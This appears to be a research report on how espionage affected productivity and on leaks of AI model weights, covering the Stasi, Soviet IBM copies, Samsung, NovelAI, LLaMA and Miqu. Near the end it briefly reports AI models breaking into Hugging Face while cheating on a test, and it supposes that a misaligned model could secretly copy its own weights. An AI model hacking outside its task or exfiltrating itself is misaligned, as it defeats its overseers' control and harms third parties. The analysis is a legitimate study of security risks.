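The Stasi's database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that arrived between 1968 and 1989. Evaluators recorded the date, source and a few keywords for each, such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy". The two economists matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors and so placed 151,627 pieces in at least one sector. Nearly 3,000 informants supplied the material. The median informant sent four pieces, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

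To measure the effect, Glitz and Meyersson used total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantity of labour and machinery doesn't explain. They assumed that each sector produces

Y = A × K^0.33 × L^0.67

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers and A is TFP. If two factories have the same staff and the same machines and one produces 20% more, its A is 20% higher. Better technology raises A, but so do better management and reliable supplies.

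They then asked whether the productivity gap between West and East narrowed faster in sectors that had recently received more stolen information. In simplified form, the regression is

Δ ln(A_W / A_E) = ρ(S / Y_E) + η × (patent gap) − θ ln(A_W / A_E) + sector and year effects

The left side is the change in the gap over the next three years. S is the number of items that arrived in the previous three years, divided by the East German sector's output in millions of euros. The patent gap is a proxy for ordinary research on both sides. The next term accounts for the fact that sectors further behind already tend to catch up faster. The sector and year effects control for fixed differences between sectors and for events that affected all sectors at once.

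The working paper's main estimate of ρ is −0.049. If a sector with €100 million of output received 140 more items than usual over three years (one standard deviation), its gap with West Germany would narrow by about 7% over the next three years (1.4 × 0.049 = 0.069). ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) gives the published paper's figure as 7.3 percentage points.

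### Cause and effect

A link between espionage and output doesn't prove that espionage raised output. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes a tight relationship between East German production of microcomputers and the number of Stasi items mentioning Intel or Zilog, two American chipmakers. But East German companies sent the Stasi wish-lists. In November 1986, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. If companies ordered information for products they already planned to make, output might have risen without the espionage.

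The bias can also make espionage look less useful than it was. When West German companies invented faster, informants had more to steal, but the gap with East Germany widened at the same time. The Stasi may also have concentrated on sectors it expected to fall behind.

Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this by looking for changes in the flow of information that were unrelated to a sector's prospects. First, they used only informants who were already active in 1970 and predicted later deliveries from what each had access to at that time. The Stasi had placed these people before it could know which sectors would do well in the 1980s. Second, they looked at productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps often because they retired or lost their jobs. Their sectors lost a source for reasons that probably had little to do with Stasi strategy.

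Both approaches gave larger effects (−0.066 and −0.121) than the main estimate, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the economists kept the smaller figure. They acknowledge that the estimate based on departures would exaggerate the benefit of spying if West German counterintelligence cracked down on spies in the sectors that were about to advance fastest. They found no evidence of such a strategy.

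They also ran the regression on the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which received none of the stolen material, and found no significant effect when they pooled these countries. When they looked at the two Germanies separately, stolen information was associated with faster growth in the East and had almost no relationship to growth in the West. The evidence for a real effect is therefore good, but its size is much less certain.

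### How large was the gain?

The estimate more than doubled over three versions of the paper, all of which find that espionage helped East Germany. In June 2017 Meyersson and Glitz wrote that the West's lead over the East would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, but their underlying figure of 0.061 log points means that the ratio of West to East German productivity would have been 6.3% higher. Their revised *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, released in August 2017, gave 9.5%. In the published version, the East-to-West ratio would have been 13.3% lower, which is equivalent to a West-to-East ratio about 15% higher (1/0.867 = 1.15).

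The value of an AI theft is usually a matter of time, but converting these productivity gains into years is misleading. East German sectors raised their TFP by about 1.5% a year on average, so the published gain equals roughly nine years of growth and the June 2017 gain about four. The same arithmetic puts East Germany's whole productivity gap in 1989 at about 69 years, which is far too long to be a measure of how far behind its technology was. A planned economy with chronic shortages would have been unproductive even with the latest Western designs.

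A safer reading is that two decades of spying closed a small part of the gap. In the June 2017 figures, the gap in 1989 was 1.06 log points and would have been about 1.12 without espionage, so spying closed about 5% of it. The published estimate suggests closer to 10%. This effect also came from thousands of people leaking information steadily, so it can't be compared to the effect of a single theft.

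In June 2017 the economists valued the benefit in 1988 at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks, far more than the annual operating budget of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service, which was 13.5 million Deutsche Marks and 17.5 million East German Marks. That comparison leaves out what factories spent to use the information.

### Few valuable items

From 1980, the Stasi graded many of the items it received. It rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable", 24% "valuable" and 66% average. According to the working paper, the very valuable items account for most of the effect on productivity. One extra very valuable item per million euros of output had about 70 times the effect of one extra item of any kind. Items graded "valuable" or average had no measurable effect.

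Items the Stasi graded as low value also seem to have helped, and more than the "valuable" ones did. Still, the published paper reaches the same overall conclusion, that the returns came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information.

Stolen information also helped most where East Germany was already close to West German productivity. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the productivity gap at the start of each period.

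| East Germany's starting position | Effect on the log gap of one extra item per €1 million of output |
|---|---|
| Closest to West Germany | −0.388 |
| Second closest | −0.128 |
| Third closest | −0.065 |
| Furthest behind | −0.032 (indistinguishable from zero) |

The economists' explanation is that engineers in the stronger sectors could make better use of what they received. Earlier studies of ordinary research had found the opposite, with higher returns in industries further behind. Diminishing returns may also explain part of the difference. Electronics was far behind and received about two-thirds of all the items the economists could assign to a sector, so one more report there may have added little.

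Electronics is also the clearest case of espionage failing to close a gap. West German productivity in the sector was 376% higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. In the June 2017 simulation, the 1989 gap would have been 562% without espionage. East German electronics was therefore about 28% more productive than it would have been without espionage, but the gap still widened. ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020) cites a gain of 41% from the revised working paper.

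### Less research at home

Stolen technology partly replaced East Germany's own research. In the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information reduced a sector's later patent applications by about 0.16 per million euros of output, around half the East German average. When the economists simulated an East Germany that had no spies but did more research of its own, the extra research made up for about a quarter of what the country lost by not spying.

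Kristie Macrakis, a historian who studied the Stasi's files, judged its technical espionage a failure in the end. She argued that the secrecy of high-tech spying conflicted with the openness science depends on, and that East Germany spent money stealing technology it might have learned to develop. Glitz and Meyersson agree that spying displaced research but consider the programme a success overall.

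Patents may be a poor measure of what was lost. *Innovation Under Central Planning* (Frieling, 2021) found no significant relationship between patenting and later productivity growth across 16 East German sectors from 1950 to 1989. If East German patents did little for productivity, losing some of them did little harm. Alternatively, the research that mattered may never have appeared in the patent records, in which case nobody knows how much of it the spying displaced.

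### Soviet copies of IBM computers

IBM announced its System/360 family of computers in 1964. Three years later the Soviet Union announced its own family, called Ryad. According to Cappiello's University of Maryland thesis on Soviet computing, Soviet leaders in 1967 had to choose between continuing their own struggling efforts to mass-produce advanced technology and buying it from the West. The CIA reported that by 1969 they had settled on the IBM pattern, and Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland had joined the project. According to the agency, work on some models had begun before that decision.

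Time reported that the KGB had evidently taken an IBM 360 out of West Germany in the late 1960s. By 1970, East German engineers had themselves acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the 360. By 1973, the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

IBM's software was a large part of the attraction. The CIA thought Soviet planners hoped to run programs written for the 360, then the largest collection in the world. A compatible machine would give them years of other people's programming for free, which they could not get with a design of their own.

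The first Ryad computers went into production in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the System/360. IBM had already introduced the 360's successor, the System/370, in 1970, and the Soviet bloc later copied that too. A country that waits for each new generation and then takes eight years to copy it will always be eight years behind.

Even if copying fixed the Soviet lag in place, as is usually argued, a fixed lag can be better than a growing one. Suppose Soviet designers working alone would have started five years behind and progressed at three-quarters of the Western pace. Losing three months every year, they would have been eight years behind after 12 years, the same lag as with copying. From then on, copying would have been the better policy. Soviet leaders chose it partly because they believed the gap was already growing.

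Other problems would have held back Soviet computing under either policy. Time blamed bureaucracy, a lack of competition and a working climate that discouraged new ideas. The CIA pointed to manufacturing. The Soviet Union desperately needed Western technology to mass-produce integrated circuits, but export controls had so far kept that technology out of reach. Soviet engineers knew how an IBM computer worked but could not make its components in quantity.

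Other Soviet acquisitions had mixed results. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) argues that they often led to technical dead ends because the Soviet economy had trouble absorbing what its spies stole. It treats East Germany as a case where espionage worked.

### Samsung's memory chips

South Korean courts have recently dealt with a series of leaks from Samsung Electronics to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker of DRAM, computers' main working memory. DigiTimes' *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT* reports that a former senior manager, whom the Korean press identifies only as Kim, was sentenced to seven years in prison and fined 200 million won (about $139,000). In July 2025 the Seoul High Court cut the prison term to six years because he had cooperated with prosecutors, according to Financial News'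 *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025).

On 22 April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Jeon, a former researcher, to seven years in prison. Prosecutors had accused him of working with Kim to leak Samsung's DRAM process while moving to CXMT, according to Lee's *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* reports that the material covered more than 600 manufacturing steps and that Jeon received about $2 million. Prosecutors indicted 10 people, including Jeon, in 2025 over leaks to CXMT, according to Profit's *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026).

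A list of 600 steps is valuable because a chip factory has to get nearly all of them right. Suppose each step independently works on 99% of chips. Only about 0.2% of the chips (0.99^600) would work at the end. At 99.9% per step, 55% would. A newcomer without the right settings would have to find them by trial and error, step by step. Stolen settings shorten that search, but the newcomer's machines and materials may differ, so its engineers still have to adjust the process.

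CXMT also hired people who knew how to do this. DigiTimes reports that other former members of Samsung's research division held senior positions there, and one of them led the second phase of its DRAM development. Prosecutors say Kim acquired Samsung data with help from insiders to support the first phase. If that is right, CXMT had both the documents and the tacit knowledge to use them, while Linwei Ding's investors in Beijing never got the chance to combine the two.

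The convictions establish that the process leaked, but not how much sooner CXMT made working chips as a result. The court that sentenced Jeon spoke of damage to South Korea as well as to Samsung, according to PC Gamer's *We have no choice but to impose a severe punishment*, but that damage doesn't measure the time CXMT saved. The 600 leaked steps very likely helped, though CXMT also had money, factories and legally hired staff.

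### What carries over to AI

The closest historical parallel to stolen weights is a captured machine such as the B-29, but the Soviet Union needed hundreds of factories to copy the bomber. A thief with a model's weights only has to duplicate a file, and the copy performs exactly as well as the original. The historical estimates therefore understate how quickly stolen weights become useful.

The industrial cases are more relevant to what happens after a theft. The Soviet Union copied the IBM 360 and then had to copy the 370, because it hadn't learned to keep up with IBM by copying the first machine. A laboratory that steals one model after another without improving its own research would be in the same position. But a stolen model can also do some of the laboratory's research, and the Soviet copies of the B-29 bomber and the IBM 360 are not good precedents for that.

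Algorithmic secrets are much more like Samsung's manufacturing process, because whoever receives them still has to make them work on their own equipment. The Stasi study is the best evidence of how much such information helps across many thefts. A small share of the items provided most of the benefit, so a thief who takes documents largely at random will mostly get items of little use. The results by sector suggest that a strong laboratory close behind the leader would make much better use of valuable secrets than a weak one would, but a rival close to the frontier also has less left to learn.

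Compute plays the same role in AI as factories do in manufacturing. Soviet engineers who understood the IBM 360 could not mass-produce its circuits, and an AI developer that understands a rival's training methods can't use them at full scale without enough chips. Compute is easier to get in one way, because a developer can rent a data centre if the owner and the law allow it, while nobody could rent a uranium plant or a memory-chip factory for three months. Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence that stolen information was more useful in sectors where East Germany imported least compared with the West. This is a small reason to doubt that secrets can easily make up for equipment that export controls keep out.

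East Germany was also largely cut off from trade, foreign investment and migration with the West, so it often had no other way to learn what the stolen documents contained. AI developers can read their rivals' papers, hire their staff and train on their models' answers. A secret that would have saved an East German factory years may save a Chinese laboratory only the few weeks it would take to learn the same thing another way, so the Stasi's results probably overstate what stolen methods would add in AI.

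Timing makes the largest difference. If a secret puts its owner *T* months ahead and a thief needs *c* months to put it to use, the thief gets roughly (*T* − *c*)/*T* of its value. From 1988 onwards, the Stasi typically took 124 days to assess items that it didn't grade on arrival. A delay of about four months reduces a secret's value to the thief by 3% if the lead is ten years, but by two-thirds for a six-month lead in AI. Carl Zeiss Jena waited 18 months between requesting the 1-megabit chip and the first recorded delivery, longer than any current estimate of the lag between Chinese and American models.

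An AI laboratory would probably work faster than the Stasi did, because its researchers can try many methods on a small model within days. An intelligence agency that steals the same secrets must first recognise which ones matter, decide which companies may see them, and pass them on without exposing its source. So a rival may gain more from what a newly hired engineer remembers than from a much larger set of secrets that reaches it through its government.

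## Do stolen or leaked weights end up in public?

At least three developers have had their weights spread publicly against their wishes, but nobody is known to have published a leading company's best closed model. The three were a start-up with an anime image generator; Meta, which had already sent its model to outside researchers; and Mistral, whose customer had a copy of an old model. States are the most able to steal a frontier model, but they have strong reasons to keep it secret. Insiders are the main exception, since an employee may have access to the weights and want to publish them.

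### NovelAI's image model, October 2022

Anlatan runs NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and pictures. In 2022 it trained Stable Diffusion, a public image model, on a large collection of anime pictures. (Stable Diffusion had reportedly leaked that August, before its planned release, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*.) Anlatan kept the new weights on its own server, and customers paid $10 to $25 a month to use the model through a website.

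The image service opened on 3 October. Three days later, hackers attacked the server and released the model and its training code, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023). Anyone could download the files and make anime pictures at home for free. The paper uses the leak as a natural experiment because the model produced only anime and so did not affect the markets for other styles of art.

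Hobbyists soon mixed the leaked weights into other anime models. If two models descend from the same base, a user can merge them by averaging their numbers one by one:

θ_merged = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two models, and λ sets how much each counts. Merging requires no training, and the result can keep skills from both models. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) describes a test in which a Stable Diffusion model was trained on the cartoon *Naruto* and then merged with another model, and the merged model could draw in that style. A merged file matches neither original, so its users may not know that it contains stolen material.

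On 30 November Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a repository that linked to the leaked files and contained code copied from a private repository. Anlatan had caught the same user distributing its model once before. Other users had already copied the repository, and Anlatan listed 23 of these copies for removal.

The company survived the leak and went on to build better models, including the one described in Ossa, Doğan and colleagues' *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024). It also described several of its early training methods in a NovelAI blog post that did not mention the leak. In August 2024 the company published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use, as the file history of NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full* shows. By then the model was nearly two years old and probably had little commercial value left.

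### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

Meta restricted access to its language model LLaMA because of the failure of Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts that it had openly released in November 2022. Meta shut down Galactica's public demo after three days of criticism because the model cited papers that did not exist. Researchers who wanted LLaMA in February 2023 had to apply for it, and Meta offered no commercial licence, as Goldman recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (2024).

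In early March a member of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the model, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. People who download a file through a torrent also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The link spread quickly, and someone asked Meta to add it to the company's GitHub page, CyberScoop reported. Meta had already given copies of the model to outsiders, so whoever posted the torrent did not need to break into the company.

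Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the model. It did not deny the leak, and told Vice that its way of sharing models with researchers still balanced "responsibility and openness".

VentureBeat credits the LLaMA leak, not Meta's release, with giving developers around the world full access to a model of that quality for the first time. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* calls LLaMA "half-published, half-leaked" and says it started an open-source movement for language models. Some early work on LLaMA did not depend on the leak, such as Stanford University's Alpaca project, which got the weights from Meta.

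### Did the leak lead to Llama 2?

On 18 July 2023, about four and a half months after the leak, Meta published its next model, Llama 2. This time anyone could download the weights, and all but the largest companies could use them commercially.

The best evidence that the leak mattered comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told Goldman that demand for the leaked model had surprised Meta's leaders. People wrote to him, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer asking Meta to open the model up, and the leaders began to debate the next release in weekly calls. Although the leak could create this demand, it could not satisfy it, because a law firm that liked the leaked model, for example, still had no licence to build a business on it.

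However, Meta had been leaning towards openness for years. LeCun says that before he agreed to join in 2013, he asked whether Facebook would publish its AI work. In *Why Meta opened up*, Nover traces the decision to release an open model to early 2023, when Meta felt left behind by ChatGPT. Before the leak, LeCun proposed an open model, the legal team objected, and Zuckerberg sided with LeCun.

Zuckerberg also had business reasons. He argued that outside developers would improve an open model, and that Meta could afford to give it away because, unlike OpenAI, it didn't depend on selling access to models. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's closed system, after Apple and Google had imposed rules on Facebook's apps.

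The leak also gave Zuckerberg's opponents an argument. In June 2023 two senators complained to him that Meta had put a powerful tool "in the hands of bad actors". A more cautious company might have responded by keeping the weights of its next model private.

The leak therefore probably made the decision easier, and perhaps faster, but Meta would plausibly have opened a later model anyway. LeCun was recalling events more than a year later, and he had always wanted an open release, so he may overstate the role of public demand.

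### Mistral's "Miqu", January 2024

On 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unknown language model to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral, and some people guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model, VentureBeat reported.

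Quantising a model means rounding its weights so that they take up less memory. Miqu appears from its name to have 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 35 at four bits. Quantisation made the leaked copy easier to download and to run on modest hardware, but less precise. Another user soon produced an unquantised version, which is more convenient for further training.

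Mistral had built the closed model on Llama 2, which Meta had published, and finished its main training about four months before the leak. Even so, Miqu could compete with the best models available for download. It equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, in most of the first informal tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

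Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. He commented under the upload that the poster "might consider attribution", and said publicly that Mistral had made good progress since.

### Leaks in 2026

No similar leak of a major closed model's weights is known from 2025 or 2026. The closest cases all involved Anthropic, and in each one something other than weights got out.

In March 2026 a default setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public. They included draft announcements of the then-unreleased Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). In April outsiders gained unauthorised use of the model, but using a model through someone else's account doesn't give the user its weights. One security specialist told Fortune (2026) that if a random online forum could get in,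 China must have done so already, but the forum's access doesn't prove that China had it too.

Anthropic also accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Futurism's *Rules For Thee* notes that the leak did not include weights but showed how Anthropic gets its models to work as autonomous agents. Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations taken off GitHub. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, one programmer kept the code available by using AI tools to rewrite it in other programming languages.

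### Who would publish a frontier model?

The table matches possible thieves to RAND's attacker classes, which run from hobbyists (class 1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (class 5). The third column is a rough judgement that assumes the leading companies are at security level 2 or 3.

| Possible source | Class | Chance of getting a frontier model | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
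| State, top-priority operation | 5 | High | Secret use |
| State, standard operation | 4 | Fairly high | Secret use |
| Criminal syndicate | 3 | Moderate | Sale or extortion |
| Insider acting on principle | 3 | Moderate, helped by existing access | Publication |
| Outside activist | 1 or 2 | Low | Publication |
| Partner with an authorised copy | None | Depends on what the developer shares | Accidental or careless leak |

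A state that publishes stolen weights gives them to its own rivals as well. The theft also becomes public, which invites sanctions or other retaliation, and the owner will look for the intruder and tighten its security. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish for the diplomatic reason alone, and adds that a state may get only one chance to steal. In simple terms, a state gains from publishing only if

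D > A + F + R

where D is the value it places on hurting the owner, A is the advantage of having the model to itself, F is the value of future thefts it would lose, and R is the expected cost of retaliation. A shrinks as the model ages, which might tempt a state to publish an old one. But D shrinks too, because most of the owner's customers will have moved on to newer models.

A state that steals weights can also benefit from keeping the theft secret. *The AI in APT* (Sarah A, 2026) compares the theft of weights with Britain's breaking of the German Enigma cipher. German commanders kept using the machine because they didn't know the British were reading their messages. A state could similarly search a stolen model for weaknesses and exploit them for as long as the owner's customers relied on the model.

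Criminals who want money may try to sell what they steal. According to Wiz, a group called TeamPCP claimed in May 2026 to have broken into GitHub's internal repositories and allegedly offered the source code for sale. A seller of model weights would have a reason to keep them off the internet, because a model that everyone can download for free is hard to sell, but any buyer might leak them. Extortion is more likely to make weights public, because a gang that doesn't carry out its threat to publish will find the next victim less willing to pay.

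Activists who think nobody should own powerful AI have the clearest motive to publish stolen weights, and Banerjee lists this motive among the reasons someone might steal a model. Few of them could get past a frontier developer's defences from outside. An employee who shares their views would have much easier access to the weights, but would still have to move terabytes of data unnoticed and risk prosecution.

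Partners can leak weights without a motive. Both language-model leaks, LLaMA and Miqu, happened after the developer had given copies to people outside the company. Developers can largely avoid such leaks by running the model themselves instead of sharing copies.

Banerjee also mentions that a misaligned model might steal its own weights by copying itself to an unmonitored server. It would presumably keep the copy hidden.

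### Cheap break-ins and hostile states

The thieves most able to steal a frontier model therefore seem the least likely to publish it. This could change if AI makes hacking easy enough for activists and small gangs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face without human direction while trying to cheat on a test, using at least three previously unknown security flaws. A small group with similar models could attempt operations that once needed a large team, though defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems first.

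The next table shows how much the mix of thieves matters. All its figures are illustrative.

| Thief | Chance of publishing | Share of thefts now | Share if break-ins become cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2% | 70% | 30% |
| Criminals | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Insiders and activists | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Multiplying each share by the chance of publishing and adding the results implies that 15% of thefts end in publication now, and that 32% would if break-ins became cheap. Thefts would probably rise too, so the number of published models would more than double. Banerjee considers this scenario very unlikely and says that even then he would worry more about states. For publication, the weaker thieves matter more, though he may be right about most kinds of harm.

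A state might also publish stolen weights to destroy a leading developer's revenue. States do sometimes publish what they steal. In 2018 American prosecutors charged twelve Russian intelligence officers over the theft and release of Democratic Party emails during the 2016 election. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because stolen emails hurt their owner only when people read them, whereas a thief can benefit from a model while keeping it secret. The precedent best fits a state with few chips and no serious AI project, which would give up little by publishing.

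The commercial damage might be smaller than such a state hoped. Large companies in America and Europe would hesitate to run a stolen model, and the owner could offer them a newer one. NovelAI and Mistral both survived their leaks, although neither had spent billions of dollars on the model it lost. A state that wants cheap competition for American companies can also let its own developers publish open-weight models, which isn't theft unless the models contain stolen work.

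### Why publication cannot be undone

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, explains that a developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them. Hosting sites can delete the files, but people who have already downloaded them can share them in other ways. The same is true after a leak. Suppose 8,000 people have copies and the owner has a 99.9% chance of eliminating each one. The chance of eliminating them all is 0.999^8000, or about 0.03%, and a single surviving copy is enough to make more.

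Some people deliberately preserve copies of open-weight models. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes a members-only site that stores them as torrents so that they outlast the sites that host them. Members earn credits for sharing files, at four times the normal rate if they hold the only copy. On 30 November 2026 the site's public catalogue listed 33 models, including 23 modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The catalogue totalled about 936 gigabytes, less than half of the 2 terabytes that Dean assumes for one frontier model. Volunteers probably could archive a frontier model, but its size would make this difficult.

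Harmful models are also hard to remove. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan users who make fake nude pictures, collected 4,216 working links to models that the community shared. It concludes that platforms should focus on preventing such models from being published, because deleting them afterwards is rarely permanent.

The law has more effect on very large models. NTIA points out that these are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be found and will usually obey a court order. People could run NovelAI's model on a home computer, but a frontier model needs far more hardware, so the model's owner could stop many companies from offering it openly even while the file stayed available. Court orders wouldn't stop a foreign government, or a criminal group willing to rent chips under a false name.

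### How a developer could recognise its model

If someone publishes stolen weights unchanged, the owner can identify them by comparing the files. Light further training changes most of the weights only slightly, so the owner could still recognize the model from a close match. Two models trained separately from different random starting points would not match this closely, even if they behaved alike.

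The comparison is impossible if the thief only lets people send questions to the model. For that case, Banerjee suggests training the model to give a set answer to a secret phrase. The owner types the phrase into the suspected service and checks for that answer. If the answer is a random ten-digit number, an unrelated model would produce it by chance about once in ten billion tries. Distillation would probably not copy this behavior, because nobody collecting the model's ordinary answers would happen to type the phrase.

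A thief can try to remove such a mark by training the model further or merging it with another. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging* proposes that the owner alter the weights before release so that the model works normally alone but produces incoherent pictures after a merge. The test covered small image models, and a determined thief might find a way around the defense.

A secret phrase shows whose model it is, but not who leaked it. To find the leaker, a developer can give each customer a slightly different copy. Mistral had watermarked Miqu, and within days Mensch knew that a customer's employee had leaked it, but he didn't say whether the watermark was how he knew. None of these methods helps against a state that runs the model only on its own machines, because the owner can't inspect the file or query the model.

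## Do leaks make powerful open-weight releases more likely?

Stolen secrets can lead to an open-weight model even if the thief never publishes them. A rival can use stolen methods, or answers it has collected by distillation, to build its own model and publish the weights. Several Chinese developers publish their best models, so a leak to one of them could bring a powerful open-weight release forward by a few months. The leak could also make that release less likely by moving the developer's model closer to the frontier, where companies and governments have more reason to keep it closed.

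No public evidence links an open-weight release to secrets stolen by a spy or an employee. In the closest case, American agencies accuse Moonshot of distillation, that is, of using Claude's answers to train Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to original changes in the model's design, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

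### The chance of a public equivalent

Suppose a company has a powerful closed model. By a given date, the public could have an equally capable one because someone leaked the weights, or because a rival matched the model and published its own. The chance that at least one of these happens is

P = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − rF)

where d is the chance of a public leak by that date, F is the chance that a rival has matched the model by then, and r is the chance that a rival that has matched it publishes. The formula treats the leak and the rival's release as independent.

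The numbers that follow are illustrative. If a rival is certain to have matched the model (F = 1) and d is 0.02, cutting r from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces P from 0.80 to 0.51. The direct leak barely changes P here, which would be 0.80 and 0.50 without it.

A theft of methods raises F at early dates because the rival catches up sooner. If the rival would have caught up within a year anyway, the theft doesn't change F at 12 months. In the table, F at four months is 0.2 without a theft and 0.6 with one, and F at 12 months is 1 in every case.

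| | Public equivalent within 4 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, r = 0.8 | 18% | 80% |
| Theft, r stays at 0.8 | 49% | 80% |
| Theft, r falls to 0.5 | 31% | 51% |

In the last row, the theft makes an early release more likely but a release within the year less likely. The theft would reduce the chance of a release within four months only if r fell below about 0.27, whereas any fall in r would reduce the chance of a release within 12 months.

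F should count only rivals that might publish their models. If a spy gives the methods to a military laboratory that keeps its models secret, the theft does not make an open-weight release more likely.

One company's decision matters less when several could publish a similar model. If four rivals have all matched the model and each independently has a 50% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. But if one government decides for all four and has a 50% chance of letting them publish, the chance that any of them publishes is at most 50%. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so Beijing's policy matters more than any one company's.

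### Why followers give their models away

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek became famous by publishing R1. Cheung and Wang quote Li Zixuan, who leads product strategy at Z.ai, as saying that a company can publish its model and still earn money from paid access and partnerships. He added that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to a model on the company's own servers. Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, noted in July 2025 that Moonshot and Baidu had also just switched from closed to open releases.

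A company that lacks the chips to serve all its customers loses less business by publishing its model's weights and letting other companies host it. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, Scientific American reports. Few customers could run a model of that size themselves, because the hardware to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

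Webster adds that DeepSeek's success showed Chinese start-ups how much attention an open release can attract when they need investors and staff. Developers who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may also buy more of its cloud services. Free models also put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, and a follower with little revenue to protect can release them at little cost.

The Chinese state benefits too. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a published model, which helps them compete with Nvidia. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, according to Cheung and Wang. Government offices, banks and the military can run a published model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

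Open models also support China's diplomacy. Just before Kimi K3's release, China was preparing to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founding members. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's offer to lead AI governance would gain little support without Chinese models that are used around the world. A Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang expects countries that adopt the models to also accept Chinese technical standards.

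These reasons apply whether or not a model contains stolen methods. But a thief has an extra reason to be cautious about releasing a model, because the victim can download it and look for the stolen methods in the weights. Many training methods would leave no recognisable trace in the weights, so this may not deter a rival that has changed the methods a little.

### Companies that have closed their best models

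As a trailing developer's model improves, the developer gives up more potential revenue by releasing the weights, because customers who would use a weak model only if it were free might pay for one close to the best. The record in 2026 is mixed.

| Developer | Recent flagship | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 | Published |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Published |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Published after security reviews |
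| Alibaba | Latest Qwen flagship as of mid-November | Withheld |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Withheld |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Withheld |

Meta fits the theory best. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes Meta's open-weight Llama 4 as a disappointment. Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, was only about two months behind the leaders, and Meta kept it closed. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* calls Muse Spark the company's first closed proprietary model and notes that Meta published neither its architecture nor its methods. AI Central also found that the supply of open-weight models held up without Meta because other developers kept publishing theirs.

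Alibaba's decision seems to have more to do with money and security. In January Chinese media described a dispute between the company's technical team, which wanted to publish Qwen's weights in full, and managers, who put more emphasis on revenue from paid access. Cheung and Wang write that the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November Alibaba had released its newest flagship without weights. They describe this as one of several steps that Chinese companies took to make their models less useful for hacking.

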